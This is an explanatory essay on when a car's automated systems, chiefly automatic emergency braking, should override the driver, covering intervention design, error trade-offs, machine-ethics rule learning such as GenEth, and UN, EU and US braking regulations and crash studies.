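# When a car should take control from its driver: which emergency interventions are agreed on and which are disputed

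## What does it mean for a car to take control from its driver?

A driver going through town at 50 km/h is looking for a street name and does not see a pedestrian step off the kerb. A camera and a radar at the front of the car detect the pedestrian, a computer calculates that the car is about to hit them, and an alarm sounds. The driver still does nothing, so the car brakes by itself. This is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all.

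Some cars can also steer around an obstacle, keep to a speed limit, or stop when the driver has fallen asleep. These are all interventions because the car brakes, steers or limits power without the driver asking for it.

Road law developed on the assumption that the driver is in command. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, concluded that a car acting on its own decision is not entirely compatible with that rule, but argued for allowing it because drivers have limits. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, went further and argued that a car is ethically obliged to intervene if it senses a threat and has a way of avoiding it.

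### From warning the driver to overruling the driver

Interventions vary in how much the car does. A forward collision warning hardly counts as one, since it only beeps, flashes or tugs at the seat belt and leaves the rest to the driver. Brake assist does more, adding force when the driver presses the pedal. Inagaki puts antilock brakes and electronic stability control, which helps to stop a skid, among the systems that amplify what a driver can do. The driver chooses to brake or steer, and the car carries out that choice better than the driver could alone.

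When the driver has not seen the pedestrian, the car brakes without the driver having decided to. Inagaki describes such systems as backing up or replacing the driver, and he thinks they change the argument about authority.

At the highest level of intervention, the car overrides the driver, meaning that its action prevails over what the driver is doing at that moment. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give the example of a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind. The car overrides the driver if it stays in its lane even though the driver is turning the wheel.

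The top two rungs can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose the car brakes while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. If the driver has seen the pedestrian and means to swerve past, the car is overruling a decision, but a driver who hasn't seen the pedestrian has made no decision to overrule. The pedal may be in the same position in both cases.

Inagaki and Sheridan use a short calculation to explain why anyone would go beyond a warning. A vehicle ahead brakes sharply and the driver does not react. Let *d* be the probability that the system recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it correctly registers the driver's inaction, and *r* the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. The chance of preventing the crash is then

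- with a warning: *d* × *n* × *r*
- with automatic braking: *d* × *n*

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, braking prevents at least as many of these crashes as warning does. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning prevents about 66% of them and braking about 94%. The model assumes that the two kinds of recognition fail independently and that correctly triggered brakes always prevent the crash, although real brakes don't always do so.

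The comparison changes when the road is safe. If *f* is the probability that the system mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, both designs misfire with probability *f* × *n* when the driver is rightly not braking. A needless beep annoys the driver and may teach them to distrust the system, but needless hard braking can get the car hit from behind. The case for automatic braking therefore depends heavily on *f* being small.

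A car can take control from its driver without being able to drive itself. The usual scale of automation comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional body of engineers. It runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5 (full driving automation). The levels describe who does the driving on a sustained basis. AEB falls outside them because it acts for a moment and leaves the driver's role as it was. Manufacturers can fit it to a car at any level, and the level does not show whether the car or the driver prevails in an emergency. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the scale remains the prevalent one, although its users do not always understand it.

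### The steps inside the system

Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a deliberately simple AEB system and ran it on drone recordings of real traffic. Commercial systems are more complex, but the sequence is easy to follow in this one.

Taking control begins with sensing. The simulated sensor covers a 60-degree cone reaching 200 metres ahead and detects anything whose centre falls inside it. Real cars use cameras, radar and sometimes lasers, any of which can miss an object or report one that does not exist.

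The program then uses each road user's position, speed, acceleration and turning rate to predict its path over the next five seconds. It checks whether any predicted path brings another road user into contact with the car. A predicted collision counts only if it persists for more than 0.3 seconds, which filters out momentary errors.

The program next estimates how much time is left. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so a pedestrian 22 metres ahead is about 1.6 seconds away. This estimate changes as soon as the car slows down, and it does not indicate whether the pedestrian will still be in the way when the car arrives.

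The system then has to determine whether to intervene. Betschinske and Peters' system brakes moderately when the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds and as hard as it can below 0.6 seconds, thresholds they based on a commercial system from 2009. A fuller design also takes the driver into account. Detecting whether a foot is on the brake is easy, but predicting whether the driver is about to brake is much harder. *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios* (2018) treats that prediction as a key to avoiding needless warnings, since a driver who is going to brake anyway does not need one.

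After the car brakes, it has to return control to the driver. With AEB this takes only a moment, because the brakes release once the danger passes. Under Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a government, industry and university programme that Inagaki describes, control should return smoothly to the driver whenever a situation exceeds what the system can handle. A car that has stopped because its driver is unconscious cannot return control to them.

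### Soft and hard interventions

A soft intervention is one the driver can cancel by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a switch, while a hard intervention cannot be cancelled by the driver. In the lane-change example, a soft version stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still turn it with extra force. A hard version ignores the driver's steering for a while.

AEB is normally soft. UN Regulation 152, the international rule for AEB in cars and vans, lets the driver interrupt the braking with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency. The regulation's examples are flooring the accelerator and using the indicator (text reproduced in the Australian Government's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, 2026).

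A hard intervention is clearly attractive if the system is always right. Inagaki (2018) describes a case in which the system detects one danger but misses another. A car is approaching from behind in the next lane, so the system locks the steering to prevent a lane change. At that moment, a petrol tanker directly ahead brakes so suddenly that braking alone cannot prevent a crash. The driver tries to swerve, but the wheel does not respond and the driver's car hits the tanker. A soft intervention would have allowed the swerve, but it would also let a mistaken driver force the wheel round into the path of the overtaking car.

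Even when an intervention is soft by design, meaning that the driver can cancel it, the driver may have no usable way to do so in practice. Emergency braking is over within a few seconds, and in that time the driver would have to notice the intervention, judge it wrong and cancel it. Inagaki, writing in 2011, thought it unrealistic to expect this.

### False and missed activations

A system of this kind can err by intervening when there is no danger (a false activation) or by not intervening when there is (a missed activation).

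| | Car intervenes | Car does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | correct intervention | missed activation |
| No danger | false activation | correct restraint |

With the same sensors and prediction method, reducing one error usually increases the other. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 2.2 metres in 1.6 seconds, which is more than the width of most cars. Someone who seems to be on a collision course 1.6 seconds before the car arrives may be out of its path in time, or may stop at the kerb. With 0.6 seconds left, the pedestrian can walk only 0.8 metres, so the prediction is far more reliable. But by that time the car is 8.3 metres away, and stopping from 50 km/h takes about 10.7 metres even at a strong deceleration of 9 m/s². A car that began braking only then would hit the pedestrian at roughly 24 km/h.

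Braking late avoids most false activations, such as braking for a person who was never going to be hit, but it allows some collisions that earlier braking could prevent. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes AEB as tuned for an extremely low rate of false activations, even though this means more missed activations, because abrupt braking is frightening and may cause a crash from behind. It proposes braking earlier and more gently, which would make each false activation less harmful and so allow designers to accept more of them.

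*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses simulations to measure the effects of one such choice. The system is a last-resort brake for an automated vehicle, set to keep false alarms rare. When other traffic crossed the vehicle's path, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, or 1.1%. It also failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, about a quarter. The design relies on the vehicle's main driving system to handle dangers that develop slowly, a backup that a car with an inattentive human driver lacks.

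Counting errors also requires a definition of danger, and Betschinske and Peters found that researchers use three. An intervention may count as necessary because the driver would have wanted it, because the situation was objectively risky, or because a collision would otherwise have happened. If a car brakes when it would otherwise have passed a cyclist with a hand's breadth to spare, the braking is correct under the second definition but not the third. Three people trained in automotive engineering judged whether the braking was correct in 204 of the simulated interventions, and all three agreed in only 73% of cases. Two manufacturers could therefore publish different false-activation rates for cars that behave identically.

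### How to measure agreement

We can look for agreement about an intervention in four places: the law, the systems drivers keep switched on, crash data, and what ethicists and the public think is right.

The law on these interventions is easy to look up but also fairly easy to misread. UN Regulation 152 sets out how automatic emergency braking (AEB) must perform, but lets each country that accepts the regulation decide whether to make AEB compulsory. The braking performance it requires applies to favourable conditions, with a flat, dry road, good light, and one pedestrian with nothing else close by.

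Drivers' settings come from people who use the system every day, but the design of the switch makes those settings hard to interpret. Where a car allows the driver to turn AEB off, the regulation requires at least two deliberate actions, and the system comes back on at the next start. Drivers who leave it on may approve of it or may not bother to turn it off. Those who turn it off may accept automatic braking in principle but be tired of false activations, a reaction that the regulation's introduction anticipates. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) predicts the same reaction from aggressive drivers, for whom early warning settings produced mostly false warnings in simulation.

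Crash data show whether an intervention prevents harm. Researchers either compare cars with and without a system or estimate how many past crashes it would have prevented. *Safety Benefits of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems in France* (2012) used the second method and assumed that AEB would act 0.6 seconds before impact. Both methods count deaths and injuries. Crash records don't include needless braking that ended without a crash, or any loss of driver autonomy, which is the driver's claim to decide how to drive, including to take some risks.

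Whether that claim is right is a moral question, which researchers study through philosophical argument, surveys and experiments. People's answers depend on what they have in mind when asked. Maurer and colleagues thought few drivers knew what an override feels like, so they had 24 people experience one in a driving simulator before asking for their opinions.

These measures can give conflicting results because each captures something different. Someone may support automatic braking in a survey and switch it off after the car has twice braked for a shadow. A hard speed limiter might save lives and still be unacceptable to most of the people who would have to drive with it. Where almost all the regulators, drivers or ethicists asked support an intervention in principle, there is near-consensus, and the remaining dispute is over how well the system works. Better sensors can settle much of that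 dispute, but they cannot resolve the objection of a driver who saw the danger, chose to accept it, and thinks the car should have deferred to that choice.

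## Can cases on which ethicists agree tell a car when to take control?

One way to decide when a car should overrule its driver is to start with cases where the right answer seems clear and look for a rule that fits them all. Anderson and Anderson (2014) built a program that does this, described in *GenEth*. Ethicists enter cases on which they agree, and the program works out a general rule that a machine can apply to new ones. The Andersons tried it on four subjects, including assisted driving.

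The program builds on W. D. Ross's account of prima facie duties, published in 1930. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise, binds us unless another duty outweighs it. Anderson and Anderson (2015) point out in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that defenders of this account gave no general formula for which duty takes precedence and held that the answer is obvious in the particular case. GenEth is an attempt to derive such a formula from ethicists' answers in particular cases.

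### The six driving cases

In the driving example the car has two options, taking control and leaving the driver alone. Five features of the situation matter:

- prevention of collision
- staying in lane
- respect for driver autonomy
- keeping within the speed limit
- prevention of imminent harm to persons

Each option receives a whole-number score for each feature. The score is positive if the option satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it, and zero if the duty is not involved. A 2 means a stronger effect than a 1. The table gives the scores in the order of the list above.

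| Situation | Car takes control | Car leaves the driver alone | Preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | leave alone |
| 2. The driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | take control |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | leave alone |
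| 4. The driver, alone in the car, starts to brake for a hay bale, but a vehicle close behind would run into the car and there is no way to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | take control |
| 5. The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | take control |
| 6. A person is ahead, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | take control |

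Case 6 is the situation AEB is designed for, and hardly anyone would dispute the verdict. Case 4 is stranger, because the car stops the driver from braking. Judging by the scores, the car would run into the hay, which counts as a less serious collision than being hit from behind and spares the driver an injury. This is sensible only if the car correctly identifies the obstacle as hay and not, for example, a concrete block that looks like it.

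In the hospital case, the car also has to recognise an emergency. It does so because the driver has set the navigation system to a hospital, but a nurse who is late for work would have done the same. The verdict depends on a person or program having scored the harm correctly before any ethical reasoning begins.

### How the program turns cases into a rule

GenEth compares the two options by subtracting the scores of the worse one from those of the better one. In Case 6, taking control is better, so the subtraction is

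(0, 0, −1, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) = (0, 0, −2, 0, 2)

Taking control is 2 points worse for driver autonomy and 2 points better for preventing harm. The program also stores the reverse comparison, (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), as an example that the rule must reject. If the rule accepted it, leaving the driver alone would count as preferable.

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples that the rules should accept or reject. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, notes that this method does not need the huge numbers of examples that other kinds of machine learning need. This makes it suitable for ethics, where there are few cases on which ethicists agree.

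The program starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule accepts no reversed comparisons. If the stricter rule also excludes one of the real cases, the program adds an alternative clause that covers that case.

After Case 1, the whole rule is that the preferable action may be at most 1 point worse on autonomy. Case 2 breaks this rule because taking control is preferable there despite being 2 points worse on autonomy, so the program adds a clause under which an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane. The hospital case requires no change at this stage, but the hay bale case requires a clause about collisions.

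After all six cases, action A is preferable to action B if at least one of these clauses is true:

- **Lane:** A is at least 1 point better on staying in lane.
- **Collision:** A is at least 1 point better on preventing collision.
- **Harm:** A is at least 1 point better on preventing harm to persons.
- **Speed:** A is at least 1 point better on keeping within the speed limit, and no more than 1 point worse on harm.
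- **Autonomy:** A is no more than 1 point worse on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and harm.

The speed clause has a condition on harm because of the hospital case. Without that condition, slowing the car would count as preferable even though the passenger might die.

A rule in this form is easy to inspect. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can show how two options compared on each feature and which rule decided between them. Anderson and Anderson add that each clause can be traced to the cases that produced it. An investigator asking why a car overrode its driver could trace the decision to a case such as the one with the hay bale.

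### What the ethicists' test measured

Anderson and Anderson tested the rules from all four subjects with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about which action was preferable. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on each question at least three of the five ethicists agreed with it.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement was still 85% (95 of 112). The lowest individual score was 75%. Most of the disagreement was about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

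The evidence about driving is much weaker than the headline figure suggests. Only eight questions concerned driving, and six of those were the cases from which the program had learned its rule, so it was bound to give the "right" answers to them. The ethicists' replies to those six show whether people outside the project share its verdicts, but not whether the rule works on new cases.

That leaves two new driving questions. In one, a driver mildly exceeds the speed limit. In the other, a driver alone in the car starts to brake for a hay bale, this time with no vehicle close behind. Five ethicists answered both questions, and two of the ten answers came from the project's ethicist.

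Anderson and Anderson expect that agreement would rise if the questions pointed more clearly to the ethical features. It probably would, but people might also disagree about which features matter, and wording the questions this way would decide that for them.

They also had to choose whose judgments to use. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth, which relies on experts, with the Moral Machine, an online project that collected the views of about 3 million people on what a malfunctioning driverless car should do. No one has shown that either group is the right one to ask about overriding a driver, who has a stake in the answer that an ethicist does not.

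### A driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver steers out of the lane to avoid them. If the car takes control, it holds the lane and hits the pedestrian. Anderson and Anderson did not try this case, but their six cases show how to score it:

- taking control: (0, 1, −1, 0, −1)
- leaving the driver alone: (0, −1, 1, 0, 1)
- difference, taking control minus leaving alone: (0, 2, −2, 0, −2)

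Taking control is 2 points better at staying in lane, so the lane clause makes it preferable. The reverse difference is (0, −2, 2, 0, 2). Leaving the driver alone is 2 points better at preventing harm, so the harm clause makes that preferable too. Each action is now preferable to the other, which by the paper's convention makes them equally good. A car following the rule would therefore have no reason to let the driver miss the pedestrian.

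If hitting the pedestrian counts as a collision as well as a harm, another clause favours leaving the driver alone. The lane clause still favours taking control, so the clauses still conflict.

This happened because the lane, collision and harm clauses each stand alone, with no exceptions, and none of the six cases involves a conflict between these duties. The program therefore had nothing from which to learn that a person's life matters more than staying in the lane.

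A simpler method would have had the same trouble. Imagine that each duty has a fixed weight and the car picks the action with the higher total. Weights of 2 for lane and harm and 1 for the rest reproduce all six verdicts, and in the swerve case they give

2×2 − 1×2 − 2×2 = −2

so the car leaves the driver alone. If the lane weight is 4, all six verdicts still come out right, but the total for the swerve is +2 and the car takes control. Anderson and Anderson reject fixed weights because of a proof in their earlier work that such weights cannot capture how duties interact. But here the method makes little difference, since the six cases are compatible with opposite answers.

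Another gap appears in a less dramatic case, where a driver is rolling slowly towards an empty parked car and has not noticed it. Nobody will be hurt, and braking prevents a dent but somewhat reduces the driver's autonomy, so the difference is (2, 0, −2, 0, 0). The collision clause favours braking. But the autonomy clause has no condition about collisions, so it favours leaving the driver alone, and the result is again a tie.

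Even the verdict in Case 1 depends on the assumption that the car, if it took control, would leave its lane just as the driver does. Both options therefore score −1 for staying in lane. If the car could instead stop safely in its own lane, its score for staying in lane would become 1, and all ten numbers would be the same as in Case 2, where the driver is wandering about an empty road. Under the rule, the car would then overrule a driver who is steering competently around an obstacle.

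GenEth can handle this if somebody enters the case. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction and prompts the user for a new feature or a finer scale. An ethicist might then add a feature for whether the driver left the lane on purpose.

The mistake in the pedestrian case is also easy to fix. If the case were added to the training set with the verdict that the car should leave the driver alone, the lane clause would need an exception like the one the hospital case added to the speed clause. This fits the view in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that ethical rules are defaults that allow exceptions.

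Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system would do, and that more cases would probably refine the rule. In *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the same program, they call the program's verdicts on untested cases provisional for this reason. But their 2015 paper presents the same six cases and the same rule, so it does not show what refinement would look like. Knowing when the list of cases is long enough is harder, because no one would notice a missing exception until someone thought of the case or a car encountered it on the road.

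### Should a car stay out of decisions that ethicists dispute?

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. The 2015 version says instead that machines should not decide where there is "no consensus at present among ethicists". This limit is stricter because it also covers cases that nobody has considered. The words "at present" allow machines to decide more cases as ethicists reach agreement.

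They expect the limit to matter less than one might fear, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. This is plausible for a machine that reminds someone to take a pill, but less so for a car, because the dispute is often about how the driver may treat other people. For example, letting a driver speed to hospital helps the passenger but puts everyone else on the road at some risk.

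When ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help show why. They may have different features in mind, give the same feature different scores, or agree on the scores and weigh them differently. In the hospital case, one ethicist might think the passenger's need deserves a higher score for harm, while another might want a separate feature for the danger to pedestrians. The disagreement about the score might end once a doctor has examined the passenger.

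However, a car could not apply the policy using the rule's output alone. The rule produces a tie in the pedestrian case, even though almost every ethicist would want the driver to miss the pedestrian. It can also produce a decision in a disputed case. Under the speed clause, the car would overrule a driver who is slightly above the speed limit and scored 1 point either side of zero, as in the hospital case, but the output would not show that many drivers object to speed limiters. Someone would have to keep a separate list of disputed cases.

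Hooker and Kim (2018) reply directly to this work in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They object that a machine may have to choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice. In a car with a human driver, abstaining at least leaves somebody in charge, although whether that makes deferring to the driver neutral is also disputed.

Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are good enough to train a machine. Experiments have found that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better than other people. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect, because the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs and did not test their intuitions, as a footnote in their paper acknowledges. Still, the Ethical Turing Test cannot rule out the possibility that all five ethicists agree and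 are wrong.

Hooker and Kim's most useful point for cars concerns autonomy. They treat an action as a plan with conditions attached, such as crossing the street as soon as no cars are coming. If I pull you back when the road is clear, I interfere with that plan. But if you can't hear my warning and I pull you out of the path of a car, I don't interfere with it, because you never planned to cross in front of a car.

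A driver who has not seen a pedestrian plans to continue if the road is clear, so by the same reasoning automatic braking does not interfere with that plan. GenEth still deducts 2 points for autonomy in Case 6, as it would for overruling a driver who has seen the pedestrian and is steering around them. On Hooker and Kim's account, only the second driver has been overruled in a way that matters morally. The deduction does not change the result in Case 6, but a rule that scores both drivers alike does not distinguish when autonomy is at stake.

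In practice, the car would still have to tell these two drivers apart by their observable behavior, although a camera that tracks the driver's eyes might help.

### Narayanan's alternative: sensors and risk curves

Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, objects to the learning step because a program may learn people's prejudices along with their principles if people supply the scores and verdicts. Narayanan proposes giving the car a few principles that nobody would dispute and letting it generate its own examples by simulation.

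The simulated car has three sensors, which measure the distance to the vehicle in front, the car's position in its lane and its speed. The program interprets the readings with fuzzy logic, in which a reading can belong partly to a category. Speed is entirely low-risk up to 40 mph and entirely high-risk from 80 mph, so 60 mph is half low-risk and half high-risk. The distance and lane readings run up to 10, and higher numbers mean more risk.

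Two "reasoners" then use these readings. One judges whether taking control is right or wrong, which stands for the car's duty in the situation. The other judges whether it is good or bad, which is meant to cover the consequences, including the effect on the driver's autonomy. Both work from the same pair of principles:

- If distance, lane and speed are all low-risk, taking control is wrong (or bad).
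- If distance, lane and speed are all high-risk, taking control is right (or good).

A principle applies only as strongly as its weakest condition. If the car is much too close to the vehicle in front and at the very edge of its lane, but travelling at 60 mph, the second principle applies at half strength. A final controller combines the two judgements, so that the car takes control if doing so is both right and good, and leaves the driver alone if taking control is both wrong and bad.

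Narayanan ran the sensors through their ranges and collected 308 samples of the controller's output, which lies on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Output | Meaning | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| below 5 | no ethical reason to take control | 227 (73.7%) |
| 5 to just under 6 | grey | 20 (6.5%) |
| 6 or more | take control | 61 (19.8%) |

A second program then searched these samples for rules. Under the rule it found, the car should take control when the distance reading is at least 5, the lane reading is at least about 8 and the speed is at least 66 mph. The learned rules classified all 308 samples correctly, and the program did equally well on samples held back from training.

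The thresholds would make a poor guide for a real car. If a driver doing 70 mph in the exact centre of the lane is about to hit a stationary lorry, the take-control principle does not apply at all, because the lane reading is low-risk. The other principle does not apply either, because the distance reading is high-risk, so the case is grey. In town the car would never have grounds to take control, because no speed below 40 mph is even partly high-risk. Narayanan chose the curves for demonstration and leaves designers to pick better ones, but the take-control principle would still require all three readings to be high together.

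The small number of grey samples is also misleading. The simulation took more samples when its output was changing quickly, so 6.5% is not the proportion of driving time that would be grey. The learned rule for this class has both reasoners at exactly 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that cases are grey when neither principle applies, rather than when good arguments conflict.

These cases were the hardest for a small neural network that Narayanan trained on the same samples. The first version put all 20 grey samples in the take-control class. A version with an extra unit and longer training classified five correctly but still put nine in the take-control class. Most of these errors disappeared only after ten times as much training. This is the more worrying kind of error for a car, because uncertainty would lead it to override the driver.

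### Do hand-set curves reduce human bias?

People chose the three sensors, drew every risk curve, wrote the principles and decided that grey should begin at 5 and end at 6, although Narayanan claims that the method lets the program learn moral rules without human interference or bias. The learned rule has a lane threshold of about 8 because the designer drew a lane curve that rises from 7 to 8. The perfect test score shows that the second program recovered the designer's choices accurately, but it is no evidence that those choices were fair.

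Narayanan accepts that designers must provide the starting point, and claims that this minimises the danger of bias. The claim has some merit, because a designer who draws a speed curve never judges a particular driver and so has fewer opportunities to favour one. But an outsider can easily notice and challenge a mistaken verdict about a hay bale, whereas few people would see what follows from starting a curve at 40 mph.

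This arrangement handles driver autonomy worst. The good/bad reasoner is supposed to take autonomy into account, but none of the sensors measures anything about the driver. Apart from an evident misprint, the two reasoners have the same input curves in the table of settings, and their principles have the same conditions, so they always reach the same result about whether the car should take control. The program cannot represent a driver who is close to the vehicle ahead because they are about to overtake it.

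A second experiment in the same paper shows that a supposedly neutral principle can include a disputed preference. A child is in the road, the car cannot stop in time, and swerving would probably kill an adult on the pavement. Narayanan includes among the "uncontroversial" principles that evasive action is good if the pedestrian is young. One of the rules learned from the simulation then has the car brake and continue straight ahead if the person in the road is over 30. Many people would object to a car that uses age to decide whom to hit, and the preference for sparing the young came directly from the person who wrote the principle.

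Narayanan considers how much power such a program should have. It might only evaluate the car's behaviour afterwards, work alongside the control system, or have to approve the car's actions in advance. Evaluating behaviour afterwards would be a sensible place to start with either method, since nobody would then die because of a tie or a grey result.

### Later work

Research of this kind appears to have moved away from cars. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a robot that looks after older people, first in simulation and then in a real machine. Medicine has four widely taught principles (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), but these do not settle what to do when they conflict, so *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) proposes a formal system of argument to resolve such conflicts. *(No) Separation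 of Concerns* (2026) reports the same difficulty among software engineers, who know the principles but cannot tell which takes precedence.

Other researchers now use agreed or expert answers to examine language models. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) collected 51 dilemmas from scientific research, each with a short expert opinion. One expert's opinion is weaker evidence than the consensus GenEth requires, because another expert might have resolved the dilemma differently.

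*MedConstBench* (2026) scores language models' answers to questions of medical ethics on twelve criteria, from 0 for not met to 2 for fully met, and averages the results over the four principles. The scores measure how well an answer deals with each principle, although they look similar to GenEth's. An answer could receive full marks for both autonomy and harm without settling which should prevail.

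## Should a car brake when its driver does not?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has wider support than any other intervention. Carmakers already fit it to almost all new cars in the United States, the European Union requires it, and safety groups want stricter rules for it. Even the trade association suing to block the American rule represents companies that sell AEB. Carmakers, regulators and safety groups disagree about how well it has to work, especially about the speed from which a car must be able to stop by itself.

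### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle and brakes with a constant deceleration *a*. It stops after *v* / *a* seconds. Its average speed during that time is *v* / 2, so it travels *v*² / 2*a* before stopping, and it avoids the obstacle only if it starts braking at least that far away. Dividing this distance by the speed gives the time to collision at the last moment when braking still works:

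time to collision = (*v*² / 2*a*) / *v* = *v* / 2*a*

A deceleration of 8 m/s² is hard braking on a dry road, while 5 m/s² is a plausible figure for a slippery one.

| Speed | Distance needed at 8 m/s² | Last moment at 8 m/s² | Last moment at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 1.7 s | 2.8 s |
| 145 km/h | 101 m | 2.5 s | 4.0 s |

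Doubling the speed doubles the time needed and quadruples the distance. Brakes also take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so a real system has to start braking a little earlier than the table shows. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving ahead at a steady speed, *v* is the difference between the two speeds.

Betschinske and Peters' simulated system brakes fully only when the time to collision falls below 0.6 seconds. By the formula, full braking from that moment can stop a car only if it is travelling at about 35 km/h or less. To stop from 100 km/h, a system has to start braking almost three times as early, when a collision is less certain because the vehicle ahead may turn off or the driver may be about to change lanes. At that speed, steering around an obstacle can take less time than stopping, so an attentive driver who plans to steer may still be heading straight for it when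 it is too late to stop.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 152, which covers cars and vans, requires fairly little at high speed. Under the version that came into force in 2020, AEB must work for a vehicle ahead at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and brake at 5 m/s² or more. On a dry test track, the car must avoid a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h and a crossing pedestrian at up to about 30 km/h. Above those speeds it only has to slow down. A car that approaches at 60 km/h can still hit the stationary car at 35 km/h and pass, with about a third of its original kinetic energy left at impact.

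UN Regulation 131 is the counterpart for lorries and buses. Its first version required a lorry approaching a stationary vehicle at 80 km/h to slow by only 10 km/h before hitting it. A later revision requires the lorry to avoid the crash from speeds up to 70 km/h and adds a test with a pedestrian.

The EU's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, has required all new cars and vans to have automatic emergency braking (AEB) that responds to other vehicles since July 2024, and to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. Most new lorries and coaches have needed AEB since 2015 under an earlier law. The regulation also requires cars to have systems that help them stay in lane, help the driver keep to the speed limit, detect drowsiness and distraction, and record data around the time of a crash. Like UN Regulation 152, it lets drivers cancel an AEB intervention or deliberately turn AEB off.

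The United States has the most demanding rule. In 2021 Congress ordered the national road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to set a minimum standard for AEB. The result was Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), issued in May 2024 and slightly revised that November. As NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains, it has these main requirements:

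- The system must brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and with a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h.
- In track tests at speeds up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead or the pedestrian dummy at all.
- The car must pass two tests for false activation.
- The car must alert the driver if the system malfunctions, including when something blocks a sensor.
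- The car may not have a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

At 130 km/h the system therefore has to brake, but no test checks whether it stops the car in time. In the fastest tests a robot also presses the brake pedal, though too weakly to prevent the crash, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to supply the rest of the braking. The American and UN rules still differ widely. By the formula, a car travelling at 40 km/h must brake about 0.7 seconds before impact to avoid a stationary car, and one travelling at 100 km/h must brake about 1.7 seconds before.

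### How many crashes AEB prevents

*Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes of American cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without a warning. For cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 50%, or 56% counting only crashes that injured someone. These results fit Inagaki and Sheridan's calculation.

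The largest study, from 2025, covers 98 million vehicles and comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, so the systems seem to be improving modestly.

Careful people may buy safer cars, or drive them less, and a comparison like this has to allow for that. PARTS did so by using crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which AEB should not affect, to measure how much each group was exposed to traffic. The method is sensible, but if needless braking causes some of those crashes, it will hide some of that harm and make AEB look better than it is. The error would probably be small. Even if AEB made such crashes 5% more common, a measured reduction of 50%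 would really be 47.5%.

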